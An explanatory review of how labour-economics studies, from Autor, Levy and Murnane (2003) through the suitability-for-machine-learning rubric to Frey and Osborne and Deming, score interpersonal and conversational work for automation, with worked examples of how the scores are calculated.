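# Interpersonal and conversational work in studies of job automation

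## How researchers score jobs for automation

Studies of job automation estimate which kinds of paid work machines could take over or speed up. Economists and computer scientists have published them steadily since the early 2000s. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that bodies such as the OECD and the International Labour Organization rely on these studies to describe which workers AI may affect. Many of the older studies gave low automation scores to interpersonal work, meaning work whose result depends on dealing with another person, such as answering a caller, selling a house or comforting a patient. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that can read, write and converse, have put those scores in doubt. The extent of the doubt depends partly on how researchers produced the scores and what they measure.

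### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of this research starts from tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as answering a complaint, and an occupation is the bundle of tasks that makes up a job. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) distinguish a task, which produces output, from a skill, which is a capability the worker brings to the task.

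A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over some of them and not others. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, although they cannot check a signature or chat with the customer. The example comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which set the pattern for most later work. *The Skill Content* compares the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Both carry out stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency. The paper therefore calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code.

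"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change", the founding paper of the field, predicted that cheaper computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more valuable in nonroutine tasks that involve analysis or interaction. It classed persuading, selling and managing others as nonroutine. But it did not treat dealing with people as safe in itself, because it classed "repetitive customer service", such as a bank teller's work, as routine and predicted that machines would replace a good deal of that labour.

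To test the prediction, Autor and colleagues combined the US Department of Labor's ratings of occupations with employment data for 1960 to 1998, and expressed each kind of task as a percentile of its 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, nonroutine interactive work rose by 11.5 percentile points and routine cognitive work fell by 8.7. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and it was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. These results fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence about conversation, because the only measure of interactive work was a rating of how much responsibility a job carries for directing, controlling and planning an activity. The handbook behind the ratings gives prosecuting a case in court and commanding a fishing crew as examples. Such a rating captures the interactive work of managers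 and lawyers much better than that of care assistants or helpdesk staff.

### Polanyi's paradox, and the way round it

Computers could not take over persuasion because people cannot fully explain how they do it. Economists now call this difficulty Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can tell when a customer is about to lose patience, but few could write down how they know, and a programmer cannot code a rule that nobody can state. Autor and colleagues limited their claim to the technology of the time, writing that tasks that need flexibility and complex communication "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". In a footnote, they mentioned that pattern-recognising software was in development and that speech recognition could then handle only rudimentary conversation.

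Machine learning, in which software improves at a task through experience, avoids the paradox because it doesn't need a stated rule. Autor (2022), in *The labor market impacts of technological change*, uses the example of a chair. A programmer trying to define one struggles to say how many legs it needs, whether it must have a back, and whether a stool counts. A learning system instead learns which features go with the label "chair" from a large set of images that people have already labelled, then applies the pattern to new images. Autor reverses Polanyi's line, writing that "computers now know more than they can tell us," since nobody writes the rule and nobody can easily extract it afterwards.

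Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) write in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* that a machine can learn a task when someone can measure both the actions and the results well enough for it to work out how one leads to the other. Interpersonal tasks vary a lot in how well they can be measured. A call about a wrong bill leaves a transcript and a corrected bill, but a talk with a frightened patient may leave no record, and nobody has a good measure of whether it helped.

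When computers could only follow instructions, researchers could sort tasks by asking whether anyone could write the instructions down. That rule no longer works because computers can also learn from examples. Autor concedes that the task approach now makes fewer clear predictions, and that it is harder to say what AI cannot do than what it can. Researchers have mostly responded by asking raters to judge, task by task, what the technology can do.

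### From a list of tasks to a score for a job

Almost all raters take their list of jobs and tasks from O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has more than 19,000 task statements, linked to over 2,000 "detailed work activities", each of which describes an activity that several occupations share. It lists 1,016 occupational titles and has data for 923 of them. According to the guide *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, occupation analysts first filled the database, and surveys of workers and occupation experts now keep it up to date.

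The list has gaps that matter for human-facing jobs, in which workers spend much of their time with customers, patients, pupils or clients. A task stays on an occupation's list only if its relevance rating is at least 25%; before release 29.0 the threshold was 10%, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Things that workers do without thinking of them as tasks may never reach the list. In *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of how language models might affect work, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the task approach may systematically leave out skills that a job tacitly requires. Activities shared between occupations can also hide differences in how people work. In their sample, casino cashiers and online merchants have the same detailed work activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", though the cashiers do it face to face and the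 merchants at a keyboard.

Raters then score each task using a rubric, a fixed list of questions or rules. The raters vary by study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues paid online crowd workers to score how suitable activities were for machine learning. The economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne labelled some occupations themselves and trained a classifier to estimate the rest. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Mouchel and colleagues used seven language models and no human raters.

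Most later work borrows the Eloundou rubric, which asks whether access to an LLM would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would do this, ½ if it would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. People and GPT-4 chose the same label for about 66% of tasks. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so most of those scoring counselling tasks were not counsellors. Both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble scoring meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and counselling, where a norm calls for human empathy, so much of the uncertainty in these scores concerns interpersonal work.

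The last step is an average. Suppose a clinic receptionist has three tasks. Answering questions by phone scores 1. Changing appointments in the clinic's own booking system scores ½, because the AI system would need software to reach it. Calming upset patients at the desk scores 0. Counted equally, the three tasks give the job a score of 0.50. Eloundou and colleagues give double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as core; if the calming is the only one that is not core, the same ratings give 0.60. Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its estimated share of working time:

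occupation score = sum over all tasks of (share of time × task score)

If the phone takes half the day, the bookings three tenths and the calming one fifth, the result is 0.65.

Even that figure depends on the ½. The receptionist scores 0.50 if software that nobody has built yet gets no credit, and 0.80 if it gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues found that changing this setting can reverse a result. At half credit, the version of their index adjusted towards actual use of the AI system Claude counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did, but it counted more when they included only tasks that a model could speed up unaided. They rightly call the setting "a choice that no data can settle", because it is a decision about how much unrealised potential should count today.

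### What a score leaves open

A score of 0.65 does not mean that 65% of the receptionist's job will disappear. Public debate often confuses four separate questions here, though the answer can be yes to one and no to the next.

Technical feasibility is whether a machine can do the task to an acceptable standard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their rubric measures only this, not the economic, legal or cultural factors that determine whether anyone uses the machine.

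Exposure is a looser idea, the judgement that a technology could do a task or greatly speed it up. It does not distinguish automation, where the machine does the task, from assistance, where a worker does it with the machine's help. This can make scores for human-facing jobs misleading. Social work, for example, may score highly because an LLM can halve the time that case notes take, but that score would not show whether a machine could meet with families.

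Adoption is whether firms and workers use the technology. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds that people in more exposed occupations use generative AI more at work. The link shrinks by a third when the analysis controls for workers' skills and computer use, and to about half its original size when it also controls for their employer and industry. Some people in the least exposed occupations use it too. Records of actual use appear to cover fewer tasks than any exposure index. Mouchel and colleagues matched O*NET tasks to records of what people do with Claude and found enough use to register on only 7.6% of them. That figure understates use because it excludes other companies' products and any task that the 2023 scores rated as unexposed.

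Change in employment is the outcome least directly tied to a job's automation score. If a machine makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment rises, but if they don't, employment falls. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, explains this and reports mixed evidence. US firms that adopted AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while in Denmark the economic effects were less than 1%. Scores based on today's tasks also leave out jobs that do not exist yet. Autor cites an estimate that more than 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the census did not have in 1940. Several of the newer titles are for interpersonal work, including mental-health counsellor (1970) and drama therapist (2018).

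### Kinds of interpersonal work

"Dealing with people" covers tasks that have little in common technically, so it helps to separate five kinds. A call-centre agent gives information, such as where a customer's parcel is. A maths tutor explains, which is harder because the listener has to end up understanding. An estate agent persuades and negotiates with a buyer and a seller who want different things. A site manager coordinates work, for example by getting the electricians in before the plasterers. A nurse cares for people, which involves much more than talking to them.

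Conversational work is the part of interpersonal work that needs only talk or text. Giving information, explaining, persuading and negotiating can be done entirely by phone or chat, although a primary-school teacher who explains fractions is also supervising thirty children in person. Coordinating often can be too, if someone on the spot reports what is happening. Caring is only partly conversational. A counsellor on a telephone helpline works by voice alone, but a nurse has to be present to wash a patient.

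The 2003 scheme covers only part of this division. It treated repetitive information-giving as work computers could do and persuasion and management as work they could not, but its examples do not include explaining or caring. Later researchers have had to fill in the rest, and they fall into four groups. Some hold that interpersonal work is technically hard for machines, which protects the jobs that depend on it. Others reply that language models have removed the difficulty, at least where the work consists of words. A third group thinks the machine's ability hardly matters, because customers, patients and pupils will go on wanting a person. A fourth expects employers to divide these jobs up, giving some of the conversations to machines and keeping people for the rest.

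## How the machine-learning suitability rubric scores conversation and explanation

One widely used set of scores is directly relevant to whether interpersonal work is hard for machines. In December 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published a rubric in *Science* for judging a task's suitability for machine learning (SML). Five months later they and Daniel Rock, then a doctoral student at MIT, used a slightly longer version to score 964 US occupations from 1 to 5, with higher scores for work better suited to machine learning. The scores predate today's language models, but researchers still refer to them. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, count the 2018 study among 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and note that newer research often uses these studies as a baseline.

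The research is mixed on how well machine learning suits work that involves dealing with people. In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described parts of selling as a good fit, and in 2018 concierges, who spend much of their day talking to guests, tied for the highest score. Still, people often summarize the scores as showing that machines are bad at dealing with people, and Brynjolfsson has come close to saying so himself. In MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs*, he says that low-scoring tasks often involve "empathy, human relations, persuasion, teamwork, care, and comforting".

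### Eight criteria for supervised learning

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell built their rubric around supervised learning, the method behind most of machine learning's successes at the time, in which a system learns from labelled examples, such as medical records with the right diagnosis for each. The usual tool was a deep neural network, a model that learns by adjusting up to hundreds of millions of numerical weights. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, give eight criteria for a task that suits this method:

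1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as when a lender predicts from an application whether the borrower will default.
2. Large digital collections of such examples exist, or someone can create them, because accuracy rises with the number of examples.
3. The task gives clear feedback, and people can define its goals and how to measure them, so the system has a standard to learn from.
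4. The task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense or wide background knowledge, which the computer does not have.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision, because a network often doesn't use the intermediate concepts that a person would.
6. People can tolerate errors, because a system that learns statistically almost never reaches 100% accuracy.
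7. The thing that the system learns about does not change quickly, because the system works well only when new cases resemble old ones.
8. The task needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility, because robots were still clumsy outside controlled settings.

None of the eight criteria mentions conversation or other people. Companies can create training examples by recording their dealings with customers, but recordings are not enough when reliable right answers are hard to get. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell name psychiatric diagnosis, hiring decisions and legal cases as areas with this problem. A system can't learn much from even a full transcript of a psychiatrist's interview if two psychiatrists would disagree about the diagnosis.

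### Witnesses, patients and sales chats

The 2017 paper applies the rubric to a few occupations but gives no scores for them. In law, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell concluded that a system could learn to help sort the documents that might matter to a case, but would have much more trouble interviewing potential witnesses or working out a winning strategy. In medicine, they thought machine learning was well suited to reading scans but much less suited to discussing a case with other doctors, which is unstructured, or to comforting patients, which can be emotionally fraught. They limited this judgement to the methods that existed at the time.

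They then warned against concluding that every task needing emotional intelligence was beyond machine learning. They wrote that some aspects of sales and customer interaction were "potentially a very good fit". Their example was a simple chatbot trained on a large set of online chats between salespeople and potential customers. The transcripts record what each customer asked, what the salesperson answered and whether a sale followed, so the chatbot can learn which answers to common questions are most likely to lead to a sale.

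The eight criteria explain the difference. If a shopper asks whether a sofa comes in a smaller size, the shop has probably recorded the same question thousands of times, it knows which replies led to a sale, and a poor answer loses it one customer. A lawyer interviewing a witness has none of these advantages. Nobody can find out what the witness would have said to a better question, and the right question depends on facts about that case alone. Both conversations involve judging the other person's mood and motives, but the sofa chat is suitable because it is repetitive and leaves a record of what worked.

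This was a clear but limited break with the 2003 scheme of Autor and colleagues, which put selling among the nonroutine tasks that computers could not take over. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described a chatbot that picks answers to common queries, and did not suggest that it could negotiate the price of a house. They were more direct about call centres, which they said could switch from human to virtual assistants with relatively little change to the rest of the business, whereas driverless trucks might need new traffic laws, liability rules and insurance regulations. A close reader of the 2017 paper would have expected some customer-service conversations to be among the early candidates for automation.

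### What raters judge about a conversation

The eight criteria condense a longer rubric, which has 21 items in the 2017 version and 23 in the 2018 version. Each item is a statement about a piece of work, which raters score from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with higher scores indicating greater suitability for machine learning. Five of the statements tend to lower the scores of interpersonal work: any conversation is brief, simple and highly structured; the work needs no complex reasoning; it needs no long-term planning; nobody needs an explanation of the decisions; and it does not matter whether a human does the work.

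Only one statement in the rubric deals directly with conversation. Raters disagree with it if the work needs what MIT Better World describes as "wide-ranging conversational interaction". It made sense to score such work lower in 2017, because a system that learns one input and one output at a time cannot be trained on enough examples to cover every turn an open conversation might take. Suppose a clinic has recorded 50,000 phone calls. Thousands of those callers will have asked to move an appointment, so a supervised system can learn to recognise and handle that request. Then a woman calls to move her appointment, mentions a pain in her chest, and asks whether her son can collect a prescription. Probably no earlier call followed that order, and the best reply to her last question depends on how the clinic has dealt with the pain. Language models can reply without having seen an example of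 the same call, so the statement is now out of date.

Complex reasoning was a problem because examples record what people did and leave out most of what they knew. A transcript shows that a lawyer dropped a line of questioning, but not that she dropped it because she remembered a similar trial. Long-term planning was a problem because the feedback comes late. A social worker may spend six months gaining a family's trust, and by the time anyone can judge the result, it is very hard to tell which visit made the difference. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell give the example of video games, where systems did well at games that needed quick reactions and gave instant feedback, and less well when the best move depended on something much earlier.

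Other statements favour conversation. Four questions concern the kinds of data a task involves: speech, images, text and structured data, such as the entries in a table. Speech and text raise a task's score because machine learning was improving quickly at both. According to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, the error rate in voice recognition had fallen from 8.4% to 4.9% since July 2016, and people make mistakes at a rate of roughly 5%. A phone call consists of words, which raises its score on the data questions but may lower it on the conversation statement.

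### Explaining a decision and explaining to a person

The rubric's statement about explanation concerns whether a machine has to explain its own decisions. A neural network might diagnose pneumonia as well as an expert doctor but be unable to show how. A bank that turns down a loan may have to give reasons, which in 2017 was a good argument against leaving the decision to a neural network.

Explaining something as a service is different from justifying a decision. A maths tutor explains why fractions need a common denominator before anyone can add them, and a benefits adviser explains how savings affect a claim. A machine could be very bad at accounting for its own decisions and still explain a refund policy well, since a printed leaflet can do that.

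The wording makes it easy to confuse work that consists of explaining with work that requires explaining decisions. Someone scoring the O*NET activity "Explain regulations, policies, or procedures" will probably say that it involves explaining decisions, since explaining is the whole activity. The activity would then score lower because of a weakness that has little to do with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no test of how raters understood the statement, so it's unclear how much this distorted the scores of teachers, advisers and helpdesk staff.

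The published figures don't show how conversation and explanation scored either. The 2018 paper gives scores for eleven occupations but not for individual activities. A chart in Brynjolfsson's 2020 slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, names "Explain Regulations, Policies, or Procedures" and "Respond to Customer Problems or Complaints", but it has no numbers beside them and doesn't show whether either activity scored high or low.

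The statement about whether a human does the work raises a different problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues meant the rubric to measure only technical feasibility, but a rater who thinks patients want a human nurse will mark nursing down on this statement, regardless of what a machine can do. The rubric's score then partly reflects demand for machines.

There are reasons to count human preference in the SML score, but they better support scoring it separately than averaging it in. In some work the person is part of the product. An apology from a surgeon means little if a machine delivers it, so a machine that produced the same words would not have done the task. Supervised systems also learn from records of people dealing with people, and a reply that worked when customers believed a person was typing may fail once they know otherwise. But when preference is averaged in, a rater's guess about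 what patients want lowers a number that readers take as a limit on the technology. Preferences and technology can also change at very different speeds, and the combined score does not show which has changed.

### How much one answer matters

The researchers mostly averaged the answers to get a score. *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market*, a 2019 Hoover Institution essay by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, describes one exception. Only the highest of the four answers about data enters the average, because work can suit machine learning without involving every kind of data. If the other 19 questions count once each, a 23-question rubric produces 20 numbers to average.

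Suppose that raters score the work of telling callers where their parcels are. They give 5 to three statements: the conversation is simple, it doesn't matter whether a human does the work, and no long-term planning is necessary. They give 4 on the other 17 inputs. The score is:

(3 × 5 + 17 × 4) / 20 = 4.15

Now suppose that they score the work of talking to bereaved people on a helpline. They give 1 to the same three statements and, to keep the comparison simple, still give 4 to everything else:

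(3 × 1 + 17 × 4) / 20 = 3.55

Each answer that falls from 5 to 1 lowers the score by 4/20, or 0.20 points, so three of them lower it by 0.60. The helpline would still score above 3.47, the average for all tasks in the 2018 study. If raters also gave 1 to the statements about complex reasoning and explaining decisions, its score would drop to 3.25, still above about a quarter of all tasks. Real raters would probably lower it further by marking the helpline down on other inputs, such as how clear the feedback is.

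The example is illustrative, and the exact drop in score depends on the version of the rubric. One version has 21 statements, two of which only check the raters. In a plain average of the other 19, lowering one answer by four points lowers the score by 4/19, or 0.21, and doing the same to three answers lowers it by 0.63. If the four data questions count as one, the average has 16 inputs, and the drops are 0.25 and 0.75.

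Changing a few answers can shift a score by a large amount compared with the differences between published scores. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 0.31 across tasks in 2018, so three changed answers can move a task's score by about two standard deviations. Across occupations the standard deviation was 0.11, and the middle half of occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50. If raters misread one statement for every task in a job and answered 1 instead of 5, the job's score would shift by 0.20, twice the width of that range.

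A single conversational task hardly affects an occupation's score. If one answer changes on one of 20 equally important tasks, the score for the whole job moves by 0.01. A job that includes a very difficult conversation, such as one that decides whether a patient accepts treatment, can therefore score nearly the same as a job without one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report a typical spread of 0.596 among the task scores within an occupation, and they use it to argue that most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks. This figure seems inconsistent with the spread of 0.31 for all tasks, because tasks within occupations cannot, on the whole, vary more than tasks across the economy. The two figures probably come from different stages of the calculation. The argument that jobs are mixed does not depend on the exact number, but the number may not reliably show how mixed a particular job is.

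### Concierges, undertakers and massage therapists

The 2018 paper lists the five occupations with the highest scores and the five with the lowest.

| Highest scores | SML | Lowest scores | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 3.90 | Massage therapists | 2.78 |
| Mechanical drafters | 3.90 | Animal scientists | 3.09 |
| Morticians, undertakers and funeral directors | 3.89 | Archaeologists | 3.11 |
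| Credit authorisers | 3.78 | Public address system and other announcers | 3.13 |
| Brokerage clerks | 3.78 | Plasterers and stucco masons | 3.14 |

The 2017 paper's reasoning fits concierges because much of their work is giving information, such as where to eat or how to get theatre tickets, and many guests ask the same things. In MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work*, Brynjolfsson said that services from companies like Google could mostly replace concierges and were already doing so. He also said that machines do less well at tasks such as telling a patient about their health. Both tasks involve giving people information, but conversations with patients are less predictable and have higher stakes.

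Massage therapists are weaker evidence that human contact protects a job. Their work is mainly physical, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they treated extensive physical activity as an obstacle to machine learning. Plasterers also scored low, which human contact wouldn't explain. Raters may well have also thought that clients prefer a human masseur, but a single score doesn't show how much each reason mattered. The project page for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* describes a plan to build similar rubrics for other technologies, including robotics, which would help distinguish jobs that are hard for robots from jobs that are hard for chatbots.

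Funeral directors are the hardest result to reconcile with the usual summary. They spend part of their time with people who have just lost someone, so their job would rank near the bottom if care and comforting counted heavily against machine learning, but it ranked third from the top. One possible explanation is averaging, since funeral directors also handle bookings, paperwork and accounts, which could outweigh the time they spend with families. Another is that the raters knew little about the job. Either way, the score is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a machine to comfort bereaved people. Announcers scored surprisingly low, even though they work with speech, one of the kinds of data that should raise a score.

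Industry averages give the usual summary more support. The Hoover Institution essay reports that accommodation and food services, retail, and transport and warehousing were more exposed than education and health care. Hotels, shops, schools and hospitals all employ people to deal with the public, so the scores appear to separate short service encounters from teaching and caring. But the averages also cover tasks such as stacking shelves and cleaning rooms, so conversation may not explain the difference.

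Interpretations of the SML scores differ even for hotels and restaurants. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), a study that matches AI patents to job tasks, reports that the scores put cooks, waiters and bartenders among the occupations least affected. The scores are so close together that small changes in the ratings or the averaging method can reorder much of the list.

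### The raters and the scale

Experts in machine learning helped write the rubric, and a team at MIT tested it on a representative set of tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, for the full study, seven crowd workers scored each of the 2,069 detailed work activities. Each task then received the score of its corresponding activity.

This method is cheap and covers the whole economy, but it works poorly for interpersonal work. A crowd worker rating "Respond to customer problems or complaints" has to imagine a customer. One might think of someone whose pizza arrived late, and another of a family whose father died after a hospital's mistake. Their ratings apply to every occupation that shares the activity. The published scores use the median rating, which reduces the influence of one careless rater but doesn't correct for most raters imagining the same kind of customer.

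The patent study similarly criticizes the SML scores for placing managers among the occupations least suited to machine learning and concierges among the most suited, although both jobs depend on dealing with people. It suggests three possible causes. The statement about conversation covers such a wide range of interactions that the differences between them are hard to capture. Crowd workers may be biased, or may not understand those differences. And only one of the 23 items is about interaction, so it has little weight in the total. The last point is partly overstated, because the statements about planning, reasoning and human involvement also capture features of interpersonal work. But conversation itself does have little weight, accounting for a twentieth of the score if the data questions count as one.

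The ranking of managers and concierges may still be reasonable, since a manager's discussions are usually longer and less predictable than a guest's question about restaurants. Other indices disagree. According to the patent study, an index that rates how far AI overlaps with the abilities a job needs puts chief executives and teachers among the most affected occupations. The patent study found no AI patents aimed at such work and ranked it among the least affected. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared several of these measures and found that their predictions varied widely. The measures published since 2020 all give higher exposure to better-paid jobs, whereas the 2018 SML scores had a weak negative correlation with wages (−0.14).

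Eloundou and colleagues found more agreement between SML scores and their own measure of exposure to language models. Occupations that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, and the link was statistically significant. This suggests that the crowd workers' answers contain real information about jobs. It is weaker evidence about the scores for conversation, because the two measures could agree about bookkeepers and roofers and still disagree about counsellors.

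Scores have also shifted between versions of the study. Later versions replaced the original raters with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, and tightened the quality control. Brynjolfsson's 2020 slides give ten raters for each activity, up from seven. A later set of scores, which Eloundou and colleagues summarise for 750 occupations, has an average of 2.99, down from 3.47 in 2018. Its highest score for any occupation is 3.55, only slightly above the 2018 average. Machine learning did not become less capable, so the fall must come from the raters, the method or the choice of occupations. A score therefore has no fixed meaning, and two jobs can be compared only within the same version.

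Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the rubric would need updating to keep up with the technology. A more recent approach, by Mouchel and colleagues, separates some of the things that the SML score combines. They point out that a task may look suitable for AI on paper and still depend on being physically present or responding in real time. They therefore attach to each task six facts about its occupation from O*NET's surveys of workers, including how often people in the job have face-to-face discussions and how much responsibility they carry for the health and safety of others. They treat these facts as a description of how people normally do the work, not as a measure of exposure. The data for nursing would show that nurses meet patients in person all day, but this would not imply that a machine could not hold the same conversations.

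## Social intelligence as a barrier to automation

The SML rubric gave conversation only a small part in a task's score. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), from four years earlier, gave social skill a much bigger part. Frey and Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, and treated social intelligence as one of three abilities that machines would continue to lack. The paper is probably the best-known source of the idea that machines will struggle to replace people who deal with people. A journal published it in 2017, and by 2024 it had more than 14,000 citations, according to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024).

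### What machines lacked in 2013

Frey and Osborne started from Autor and colleagues' distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks, but thought that large datasets had moved the line between them. Google's cars could already drive in traffic, which the 2003 paper had classed as nonroutine. Frey and Osborne argued that computers could take over almost any task for which enough data existed, unless it ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and picking up irregular objects in a cluttered home. The second was creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others.

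Frey and Osborne's case for the social bottleneck was about conversation. Software struggled to recognise human emotion in real time, and struggled even more to respond to it intelligently. Programs also struggled in text-only conversations. Since 1990 the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the Turing test, had asked judges to chat with a person and a program at the same time and say which was which. Sophisticated programs had so far failed to fool them. Frey and Osborne explained this with a version of Polanyi's paradox, arguing that nobody could spell out people's common sense for a program. The only way around this that they discussed was to scan and copy a whole human brain, which they thought unlikely within a decade or two. They did not foresee that a program might pick up much of this knowledge from text.

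Still, Frey and Osborne thought machines could handle some conversation. They mention SmartAction, a company whose speech-recognition system handled calls for 60% to 80% less than an outsourced call centre, and they expected data from online courses to make interactive tutors possible.

### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To turn this argument into numbers, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. They read each job's O*NET description and gave it a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, switchboard operators and paralegals got a 1, while nurses, clergy and marriage therapists got a 0.

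They then described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings, four of which represent social intelligence:

- social perceptiveness: being aware of other people's reactions and understanding them
- negotiation: bringing people together and trying to reconcile their differences
- persuasion: getting people to change their minds or behaviour
- assisting and caring for others: giving personal help, medical attention or emotional support

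O*NET rates both how important a skill is to a job and what level of it the job needs. Frey and Osborne used the level ratings, which come with reference examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low-level example and performing open-heart surgery is a high-level one.

Finally, they trained a classifier on the 70 labelled jobs and applied it to all 702. The classifier, a Gaussian process, assumes that jobs with similar ratings should get similar answers. It estimates a number *f* for each job, which is higher the more the job resembles those with a 1, and converts it into a probability:

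P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.50 when *f* is 0, 0.95 when *f* is 3, and 0.05 when *f* is −3. A job unlike any of the labelled ones gets a probability near 0.50, so a middling probability may only reflect a lack of similar labelled jobs.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled jobs and checking its predictions for the rest, over 100 random splits. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, against 83% for a simpler linear model. In the full results, 47% of US employment was in jobs with a probability of automation above 0.7. Frey and Osborne said machines could take over these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", but did not forecast how many they would.

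### Telemarketers, therapists and estate agents

Their appendix lists the probability for every occupation. The human-facing jobs lie at both ends of the list.

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.96 |
| Real estate sales agents | 0.86 |
| Personal care aides | 0.74 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 |
| Travel agents | 0.099 |
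| Marriage and family therapists | 0.014 |
| Sales managers | 0.013 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.0078 |
| Mental health counsellors | 0.0048 |
| Elementary school teachers | 0.0044 |

Telemarketers have the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations, although they spend the whole day talking to people. Frey and Osborne explain that jobs like this involve interaction but do not necessarily need much social intelligence. A telemarketer reads from a script and moves on when the person hangs up, while a therapist has to work out why a couple keep having the same argument, and a sales manager has to negotiate and keep a team motivated. The method therefore treated high-level negotiation and care as barriers to automation, and rated scripted talk as easy to automate.

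Negotiation and care did not always protect a job. Estate agents negotiate for a living and personal care aides look after people all day, yet both have high probabilities of automation. The O*NET ratings help to explain this. Low-risk jobs averaged 48 for persuasion and high-risk jobs 32, a gap about twice the usual spread within either group. For assisting and caring, the averages were 48 and 34, but the scores varied so much within each group that they overlapped heavily. The method therefore treated managerial and professional interpersonal work as safer from automation than low-paid interpersonal work. It gave concierges a probability of only 0.21, although they tied for the top score on the SML rubric.

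### Why employers pay for social skills

Frey and Osborne explain why machines might not take over work that depends on social skills, but not why employers would pay more for it. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the Harvard economist David Deming proposes that social skills are valuable because they lower the cost of dividing work between people. He borrows his model from the theory of international trade, with workers in place of countries. Each worker is better at some tasks than others, so two workers produce more if they specialise and trade tasks. But some of that gain is lost because people misunderstand each other, wait for each other and sit in meetings. Economists call this an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. Deming's *Management skills are real and measurable, and they are seriously underpriced* (2026) illustrates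 it with the nineteenth-century merchants who shipped Massachusetts pond ice to India.

Suppose Amy and Ben design kitchens, and every kitchen needs a drawing and a cost estimate. Amy takes one day to do a drawing and three to do an estimate, while Ben takes three days for a drawing and one for an estimate. In 12 days each can finish three kitchens alone, so together they finish six. If Amy does all the drawings and Ben all the estimates, they finish 12. Now suppose half of everything they hand over is wasted because they misunderstand each other. Each makes 12 drawings or estimates, keeps four and sends eight, of which four are usable, so they finish eight kitchens. If two thirds is wasted, they finish six, the same as when they work alone. In this model, social skill is what reduces the waste.

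In Deming's model, social skill is worth more in nonroutine jobs, where workers' abilities differ more from task to task and they gain more by trading tasks. It is also worth more to people who are good at the rest of their work, because each trade is then more valuable. Deming applies the same reasoning to consultants, doctors and teachers, who in effect produce the result together with the client. He expects social skills to matter in these jobs as long as the result is uncertain and made for one person, a condition that fits therapists much better than telemarketers.

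### Employment and wages from 1980 to 2012

Deming's US data fit the model. He split occupations at the median for social skill and for mathematics. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs high in social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all US employment, while jobs high in mathematics but low in social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages rose by about 26% in jobs high in both and by 5.9% in jobs high in mathematics alone. The growth in social jobs remained when he left out managers, health workers and teachers. Among workers aged 25 to 33, the link between social skill and having a full-time job was more than four times as strong for those who started work in the mid-2000s as for those who started in the mid-1980s, while the link with cognitive skill hardly changed.

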